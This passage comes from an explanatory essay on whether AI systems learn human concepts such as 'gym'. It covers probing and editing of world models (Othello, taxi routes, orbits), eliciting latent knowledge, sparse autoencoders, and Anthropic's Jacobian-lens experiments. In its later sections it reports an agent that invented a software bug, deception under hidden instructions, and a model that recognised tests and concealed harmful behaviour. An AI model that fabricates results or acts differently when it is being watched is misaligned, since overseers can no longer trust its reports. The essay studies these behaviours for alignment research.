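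Experimenters can test both senses to some extent. They use a probe to test whether a concept can be computed from a network's internal activity. The simpler the probe that succeeds, the more of that computation the network must have done already. To test whether the network uses the concept, they edit the activity and check whether the network's predictions change to match. The best-studied networks learned from board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits, and none learned about people's wants. Those domains have exact states against which researchers can check an answer, but researchers have no such reference for whether a hotel room with a rowing machine is a gym.

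### A board of "mine" and "theirs"

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its first choice of next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible openings, the error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

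They then tried to read the board from the network's internal activity. Simple linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. A non-linear probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent. So the board could be computed from the activity, but apparently the network did not represent it in a simple form.

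In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network linearly represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, while those for "black", "white" and "empty" stayed near 75 per cent.

The reason is the same one that made the re-coded toy world hard to read. A disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the right colour every time. The network contained the information needed to work out the colours, but a probe limited to weighted sums couldn't combine it correctly.

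Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network used this board. They changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" by adding a single direction to the internal activity, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) replicated the work with smaller networks and found that edits worked about as well with four layers as with eight. Even a network with one layer played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time.

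These results support Steiner's warning that a good predictor may not use the terms its builders expect. They also show that a failed probe is poor evidence that a concept is missing. But the network's terms were still familiar ones, since every Othello player understands "mine" and "theirs". The network also almost had to represent the board, because the legal moves depend on nearly all of it, whereas an AI may be able to predict most of Charlie's evenings without knowing what a gym is.

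Later tests suggest that networks may keep only as much of a situation as they need. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. When the networks got it wrong, their board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Similarly, if a physiotherapist worked in the same building as Charlie's gym, an AI that only had to predict his taxi rides might treat a physiotherapy appointment and an hour's workout as the same thing.

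### Good directions from a bad map

A system can also appear to have learned the rules of its world when it has learned very little. Suppose players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this example to argue for testing further ahead than the next move.

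They applied such tests to networks trained on routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random wandering. All three chose legal turns almost every time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

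One of the new tests compared two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same turns are possible after either route, but the networks often accepted a sequence of turns after one and rejected it after the other. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the third network's routes, it included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Detours caused the most trouble for the networks trained on efficient routes. When the first network had a 1 per cent chance at each turn of being forced to take the legal turn it rated lowest, its share of valid trips fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, the share fell to 6 per cent.

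For two years, this was a leading example of good prediction without a coherent model of the world. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then found an accurate map inside the network trained on random wandering. In one test, they changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to an intersection one turn from the destination. The network chose the turn that led from there to the destination in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection and none when they made no edit.

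They traced the bad routes to the network losing track of its position on the map. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current position weakens, as it does late in a long trip with the destination still far away, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the taxi turns into a street that doesn't exist. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. A system can therefore have a concept and use it, yet sometimes behave as though it didn't have it. For example, an AI that books Charlie a table at a café called The Gym may still have an accurate concept of a gym.

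The rescue doesn't extend to the other two networks, however. All the figures below are percentages. The first two columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy:

| Training routes | Valid trips with no detours | Valid trips with a 75 per cent chance of a forced bad turn | Intersections identified reliably |
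|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Shortest after random changes | 96 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 51 | 99.6 |

The two networks trained on efficient routes gave excellent directions, though researchers could find little of a map in either. Vafa and colleagues' probe located the taxi about 91 per cent of the time in both, so some of the information was there, but Beckmann and colleagues could recover fewer than a quarter of the streets from either. The amount of training data may explain part of the gap, since the shortest-route network had only 120 million tokens, the units in which a network reads its data, against 4.7 billion for the network trained on wandering. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the other efficient-route network was as large as the one trained on wandering and had 1.7 billion tokens, yet its map was hardly better than the shortest-route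 network's.

These results are the most worrying for anyone who hopes that an AI will learn people's concepts by learning to predict them. People's everyday behavior is more like the efficient taxi routes than the wandering ones. An AI with records of only Charlie's ordinary evenings, such as his forty trips to one address, has no examples of what he does when something gets in his way. More varied records would help, and human writing includes many accounts of plans that went wrong.

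Even the good map is shaped by what the taxi has to do. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which turns each one allows. For 91 per cent of intersections, the network's representation was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. A smaller network trained on random wandering learned to recognise legal turns and the direction of the destination before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI's concepts will depend on what it can do. The grouping was useful here because a taxi that confused two similar intersections could still make a legal turn. An AI that books Charlie's evenings might similarly group places by how it makes a reservation, and so represent gyms as similar to restaurants.

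The larger network also represents the direction of the taxi's destination. Removing this "goal compass" made the network much worse at reaching distant places, though its turns stayed legal. The compass looks like a representation of what somebody wants, but the network never had to infer a destination from behaviour, because the destination was stated at the start of every trip.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's force

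In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Vafa and colleagues asked in their 2025 study whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all, and the trained network predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 when predictions match exactly.)

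The researchers tested how the network learned something new instead of probing its internal activity. They trained it further on some true values of the gravitational force and examined how it predicted the rest. If it already represented motion in Newton's terms, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance. A comparison model given direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

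Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed much of this failure on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. The best linear estimate of a planet's coordinates from its codes had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for working out distances, let alone forces.

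Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some random noise added to make them more robust. They then varied how many past positions each network could see, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
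| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with a short view used force to predict motion, as Newton did, while the one with a long view fitted a curve to many points, as Kepler did. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because its method is less sensitive to noise. So training for prediction alone would have favoured the network without a precise representation of force. This supports Steiner's point that predictive accuracy doesn't determine a single way of describing the world, although people invented both of these descriptions.

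The evidence is weaker than in the Othello case, since a probe shows that researchers can read the force from the network but not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can find only what researchers think to look for. This limits all these experiments, because researchers look for boards, streets and ellipses, which are concepts they already have. If a network had a good description that nobody had thought of, their results would make the description look poor.

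A Keplerian model of Charlie might be "he goes to the same address at seven on Tuesdays and Thursdays", and a Newtonian one might be "he wants to train". The Keplerian model could easily predict his weekly calendar better, because it doesn't depend on inferring his motives. But it would fail if the gym's owner moved the equipment to another street. The comparison is limited, because a single exact law governs the planets in these experiments, while Charlie's wants are vague and sometimes conflict.

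### Doubts that a network has an ontology

So far the discussion has assumed that a network has an ontology, whether or not it resembles ours. One sceptic on the AI Alignment Forum doubts this. He describes the usual picture as two stages, in which a mind first sorts its input into categories and then reasons with them. If F is the whole system, O the sorting stage and R the reasoning stage, then

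F(x) = R(O(x))

On a loose reading, the equation means only that the system behaves as though it sorted first and then reasoned. On a strict reading, the network has a point where sorting stops and reasoning begins, and researchers could read the ontology there. The sceptic argues that this two-stage picture comes from how our own thinking feels, and that ordinary training doesn't require a network to work this way. Its abstractions might be scattered through all its layers, with no separate stage that reasons about them. Or the network might be divisible at many points, each giving a different ontology, with no good reason to call one of them the real one.

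The experiments partly support him. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of an Othello game, the network often worked out the legal moves before the layer where the full board first appeared. It seems to have had a shortcut for crowded boards, perhaps based on which squares were empty. Yet editing its internal board in late positions still changed its moves as expected, so it probably used both methods at once. Beckmann and colleagues similarly propose studying a network's several ways of modelling the world, which can develop at different times and fail separately, instead of asking whether it has a world model.

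Commenters who replied to the sceptic used "ontology" in a weaker sense. One said that it mainly concerns how an agent divides up its models and its thinking, which doesn't require two stages. Another said that even a light sensor has an ontology, because it separates bright from dark. That definition covers almost anything, but the example shows that a system can draw a distinction without a separate place for reasoning about it.

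The sceptic's doubts therefore count more against Steiner's phrase "native ontology" than against asking whether an AI has the concept of a gym. The phrase suggests that the whole AI shares a single description of the world, but an AI might use one representation of gyms to predict evening traffic and another to read Charlie's messages. After the equipment moves, it could correctly predict that cars will fill the new street at six and still tell Charlie to go to the old building.

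## Can a concept inside a trained model be found and made to guide action?

If an AI predicts that traffic will shift to the new street when the gym's equipment moves there, it has some concept of a gym. But that concept doesn't help Charlie if the part of the AI that orders his taxi doesn't use it. Steiner therefore requires that an AI both represent "what the humans want" and make that representation accessible to the rest of the system, so that plans can depend on it. Builders have to find the concept among a very large number of internal values and then connect it to what the AI does.

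### A gym that looks open on camera

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why it is hard to train an AI to answer truthfully when asked what it knows. They called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is a vault containing a diamond, watched by a camera that a thief could fool, but the example works equally well with a gym.

Suppose an AI predicts what a camera outside Charlie's gym will show at seven. Its builders add a "reporter", a second program that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Will the gym be open?" They train the reporter on questions that people have answered. On Thursday the gym will be closed for cleaning, but the cleaners will turn on the lights and prop the door open. The predictor was given the staff rota and represents the gym as closed. Anyone watching the camera feed would say it was open.

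Training could produce a reporter that translates what the predictor represents, and so answers "closed", or one that works out what a person would believe, and so answers "open". Both give the same answer whenever people can see what is going on, so correct human answers can't show which one training has produced.

Incorrect labels make training favour the imitator over the translator. If the camera fooled people in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the imitator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 990. Removing the ten mistakes only makes the two fit the labels equally well again. Choosing the simpler reporter may not help either, because a translator has to work with whatever terms the predictor uses, and may grow longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. An imitator mainly needs a model of people, which a good predictor of human affairs already contains.

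### How far could a trustworthy reporter go?

One response to the 2021 problem supposes that someone has solved it and asks what would follow. It defines an "automated ontology identifier" as a method that takes a predictor and some human answers about easy cases, and finds a reporter that meets two conditions:

- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
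- Generalisation: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

These sound modest, but builders could apply the method repeatedly. Suppose the easy cases are places in Charlie's town, and the first reporter also answers "yes" for a gym in Leeds. Since its "yes" answers are always right, the builders can add that gym to the labelled cases and run the method again, with a new predictor if they need one. If they can always find a predictor whose internal computations help with a further case, they could keep going until the reporter answers every case correctly. The write-up doesn't prove that they would get that far.

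The paper expresses doubt that automated ontology identification is possible, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people want from it. Suppose a surgical machine turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. A diamond treated the same way would be as good as before. A reporter that answered correctly about both would need to know what we value in dogs and diamonds, but it learned only from factual answers about easy cases, so it is unclear where that knowledge could have come from. The paper reports an unsuccessful search for a proof that automated ontology identification is impossible.

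Commenters thought the assumptions had supplied the knowledge, because if every case has a true answer, someone has already decided how the concept extends. A reporter could instead answer "ambiguous" in disputed cases, and a planner could avoid them. Charlie's AI could send him to an ordinary gym without ever deciding whether the hotel room with a rowing machine counts. Another commenter pointed out that the assumption that a helpful predictor always exists is much stronger when the cases include contested ones, so it isn't surprising that it leads to a strange conclusion.

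The writers replied that a reporter would need to understand our values even to know when to stop. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless but mirroring it is fatal, and the geometry alone isn't enough to tell which changes are harmful. The commenters seem right that this argument doesn't rule out a reporter with limited ambitions. But the example is a good reason not to rely on a reporter's judgement of which cases are ambiguous, especially when the people teaching it don't know about mirror-image molecules.

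### Reading a concept and changing it

Researchers can also look inside a network without asking it anything. At each stage of processing, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, which we can write as h. One simple way to build a probe has four steps:

1. Collect passages that involve gyms and similar passages that don't.
2. Record h for each passage.
3. Subtract the average for the other passages from the average for the gym passages, which gives a direction w.
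4. For a new passage, compute w · h. A high score suggests that the network is representing a gym.

If h had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), w would be (2, 0), and the probe would use only the first number. But if all the gym passages were set in the evening, that number might track the time of day. Similarly, a probe trained on people's answers about which gyms are open might detect whether a gym looks open to a person, the same problem as with the reporter. Choosing the examples carefully reduces this risk.

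A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It learns a large collection of directions d1, d2, and so on, and describes each h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ Σi ai · di

Training typically minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many directions:

‖h − Σi ai · di‖² + λ · Σi |ai|

A larger λ gives descriptions with fewer active directions. People then read the passages that activate each direction most strongly and try to name what those passages have in common. One direction might respond to gyms, another to sports bags and a third to broken resolutions.

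*The Story So Far*, a survey of interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that attempts to use such maps between activity and concepts for practical work, such as detecting lies, generally failed to outperform simpler methods. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability, argues that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activity. If so, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activity well and still divide it up differently from the network. He also warns against judging a method by whether the model's output stays the same. He suggests that GPT-4 might still predict most common words roughly right if 95 per cent of its internal circuits were destroyed. The concept of a gym could be lost without much effect on the average score.

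Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the network's activity, removing that direction, or exchanging it for another, as researchers did when they edited an Othello network's representation of the board. An edit can work for some questions and fail for related ones. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model wrote about the tower as though it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. If builders made a similar edit to tell an AI that Charlie's gym had moved, the AI might give the gym's new address but leave the gym out of a list of what is on the new street.

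### Words a model is ready to say

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The researchers measured how a small change at layer ℓ affects the activity at the final layer and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

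J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The lens multiplies h_ℓ by J_ℓ, then applies the model's usual last step, which turns activity into scores for words, to produce a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate words the model could output from those it is outputting now, so the lens can show concepts that never appear in the output. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word.

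The researchers then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", leaving the rest of the activity unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

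Another test comes closer to what Steiner means by accessible. If the whole system uses one representation of France, replacing it with the one for China should change the answers about the capital, language and continent together. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent). Doubling the strength of the replacement raised this to 101 (53 per cent). The replacement worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures came where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, so either the model was using something else or the lens had found the wrong direction for the concept.

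Gurnee and colleagues also tested ordinary probes. They built a probe for the unspoken step in each of 90 questions, then split it into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but it did most of the work:

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed as intended (%) |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60 |
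| The part of the probe made up of lens directions | 61 |
| The rest of the probe | 28 |
| The rest of the probe, with the relevant lens directions held fixed | 6 |

A probe could therefore detect "gym" reliably even if most of the pattern of activity it found had little influence on the model's reasoning. Builders who changed the wrong part of that pattern would barely affect the model's reasoning.

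Even editing the right part of a model's activity changes only some of what the model does. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activity. Asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It could also still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The model evidently continued the passage using information about the language that the edit hadn't changed.

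They found the same split in a task about the width of lines of text. Replacing the model's character count changed the number it gave when asked, from 46 to 65 in one case, but didn't change where it broke the line as it wrote. They describe the lens directions as a shared workspace for reporting and flexible reasoning, which routine processing can bypass. After a similar edit, an assistant could tell Charlie that his gym was on the new street but keep sending the taxi to the old one, because the edit didn't affect its routine processing.

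Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, which outsiders can't examine as closely as it can. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is useful but doesn't replicate the main figures.

### Concepts without a word

The lens gives a direction only to concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token, usually a word or part of one. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that an AI reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. Some concepts may be spread over so many words that nobody could recognise them from the list. Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of their failed replacements, and they propose ways to find directions for longer phrases. They also report positions where they could make no sense of the top words on the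 list.

Unlike "gym", the concept "somewhere Charlie would count as having trained" has no word of its own. A sparse autoencoder might still find a direction for it, because it doesn't need concepts to have names, but a person would then have to work out what the direction meant from the passages that activate it. A probe trained on Charlie's verdicts might also find one. Both methods still have the earlier difficulties, because the examples may fit several concepts and the direction may not be the one that drives the model's reasoning.

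A concept that no human has would be harder still. One commenter on *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* noted that even if natural abstractions exist, we can expect to understand only those the AI has learned properly and people can grasp. This is less of an obstacle for Charlie, who wants something people already understand, than for builders who want to read an AI's whole plan.

The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Charlie", "gym" and "closed" could appear whether the model represents that Charlie's gym is closed or that Charlie closed the gym. Builders who want to attach a goal to a situation would need to find these relations as well as the concepts.

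### Interpreting the world-model alone

Thane Ruthenis, who wrote *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, thinks that builders could align an AI without understanding its goals or its reasoning, provided they could read and edit its world-model. With the world-model open to them, builders could define a goal in terms of the gym itself, not of pictures of it. Ruthenis suggests three ways to use what they find:

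- Train the AI further, using the concept in its own world-model to define success.
- Discard everything except the world-model and train a new decision-making part on top of it, so that no earlier goals survive.
- Write a search program by hand that looks through the world-model for plans that achieve the goal.

The second and third ways answer the objection that an AI may have a concept without caring about it, because builders would themselves make the part of the AI that cares. The target could be the operator's intended meaning instead of human values, so that the AI translates "book me somewhere to train" into its own terms as Charlie meant it.

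Ruthenis thinks the world-model is the easiest part of an AI to interpret. Planning, habits and every other part of the AI use its concepts, so they must all be able to read them. He therefore expects the concepts to share a consistent format, which would let researchers decode them all at once instead of one by one. He admits that the Eiffel Tower experiment is evidence against a single store of knowledge in the models of the time. He suggests that researchers may have failed to find the store, or that an AI may need one only when it becomes more capable.

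The workspace experiments partly support him. Gurnee and colleagues found that more of the network's components could read the lens directions than other directions, as one would expect of a common format. But the lens directions accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variance in activity at any layer. The Spanish passage also shows that a model can keep information outside this format and act on it. Decoding only the shared part would therefore give an incomplete picture of what the model would do.

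### Attaching motivation to an active concept

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) proposes a more direct approach for an AI that learns roughly as a brain does, with one part that produces thoughts and another that gives them a value. He compares the plan to hearing someone you admire enormously say that the moon is wonderful. Any thought involving the moon then seems more attractive, and you might gaze at it, train as an astronaut or fight anyone who wanted to blow it up.

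To do this to an AI, builders would wait until it had learned the concept of "human flourishing", perhaps by watching videos. They would find the activity that appears when someone in a video says those words, and then edit the AI's values so that this activity becomes highly attractive. In Byrnes's simplified picture, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

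value of thought = Σi wi · vi

where vi is the value of concept i and wi is its share of the thought. Suppose builders gave "Charlie training at the gym" a value of 10 and everything else 0. A plan in which that concept had a weight of 0.8 would score 8. Hanging up a poster of Charlie at the gym might give it a weight of 0.4 and score 4. Byrnes accepts this kind of side effect, since someone who loves the moon may also collect cards with pictures of it.

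He doesn't expect the AI to fool itself into thinking that the poster is the gym, because it would judge a plan to deceive itself by its present values, and the poster is a poor substitute under those values. This reasoning holds only if the AI can tell the poster from the gym. A commenter replied that people who can't tell a real smile from a forced one end up caring about the shape of mouths, whatever they say they value.

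Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. The activity that builders found might stand for "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'" instead of human flourishing itself, so he would check when it occurs and what it connects to before editing anything. The concept might also split as the AI learned more, and the plan gives builders no control over which part the AI would then care about. The AI would come to value useful habits, such as recharging its battery, for their own sake, and these might compete with the original goal. Builders also have to act after the AI has learned the concept but before it can resist them.

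He chose human flourishing over "being helpful and accepting correction" partly because it is easier to find, since people talk about flourishing in videos. To find the activity for sincere helpfulness, builders would have to identify a time when the AI is being sincerely helpful, which they can't do from its behaviour alone.

### Does behaviour follow?

Nobody has carried out either plan on the kind of AI it describes, but Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's behaviour through its concepts. They interrupted tasks from Haiku 4.5's training partway through and asked the model to reflect on its principles. They then trained it to give thoughtful ethical answers, but not on how to continue the tasks.

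Nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The model was asked for a progress report, and its average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the made-up bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Another test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

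The lens showed more words such as "honestly" and "truth" in the trained model's activity. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the scores rose back to 0.22 and 0.23. The concepts seem to account for nearly all of the improvement on the first test and much of it on the second. Removing them also worsened the original model's score on the second test, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the trained model's rise on that test does not come from reversing the effect of training.

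This is good evidence that a concept researchers can find may also guide what a model does, but weaker evidence that they can choose the concept precisely. "Honest" is a common word with a broad meaning, and a model that becomes more honest in general will do better on both tests. Getting an assistant to act on Charlie's idea of a gym would require a much finer distinction. In the same research, a model seemed to recognise a test by using concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. So a concept may guide an AI's actions in ways that its builders did not choose or notice.

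### Several gyms that look like one

The first comment on Ruthenis's post raised an objection that applies to all these methods. A world-model may divide the same situation in several ways, and so contain several near-copies of a concept that agree on familiar cases. Ruthenis had himself pointed out that people can be grouped by country, profession or political movement, and that each grouping gives useful concepts the others can't reproduce.

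In the toy world of ten yes/no facts, a near-copy of "training at the gym" might require only that Charlie is exerting himself inside the building, whether or not it holds equipment. The two concepts agree in all 512 states where the equipment is there. They disagree in 128 of the other 512, where Charlie is exerting himself in the building without equipment. A probe trained only on the first group would score 100 per cent whichever concept it had found. An intervention would look just as successful, because the AI would behave correctly until the owner moved the equipment.

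If an AI values a near-copy of the concept "gym" instead of the concept itself, searching hard for good plans makes the problem worse. For example, if the near-copy also covers empty buildings, and an empty building is cheaper to hire than a gym, the AI will prefer the empty building.

Builders could collect cases on which the candidates disagree and ask Charlie about them. That works for equipment, because he can say at once that an empty building is no use to him. It works less well for a concept such as human flourishing, because the cases that separate the candidates may be impossible for anyone to judge. Builders would also have to know about all the candidates. The Spanish passage suggests that they could easily miss one, since one representation controlled what Sonnet 4.5 said about the language and a different one controlled its writing. If builders attached value to the representation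 of "gym" that an AI uses in conversation, the part that makes bookings might use another.

Ruthenis replied that the concept of human values may be this muddled, but that other concepts, such as following an instruction as the speaker meant it, should be more definite. He thought that if even those came in a continuum of versions, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be false. That conclusion seems too strong, since several natural concepts of a gym could fit everything Charlie has said.

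A more cautious AI could act only on plans that rate as good under all the near-copies, much as Steiner's pessimistic rules use the lowest score. This would protect Charlie if the builders chose the wrong copy from those they had found, but not if the right one was missing. The commenter also argued that training determines which ways of dividing up the world an AI learns. If nothing in its training depended on the difference between a gym and an empty building, no search of the finished model would find the concept, and the builders would have to change how the AI learns.
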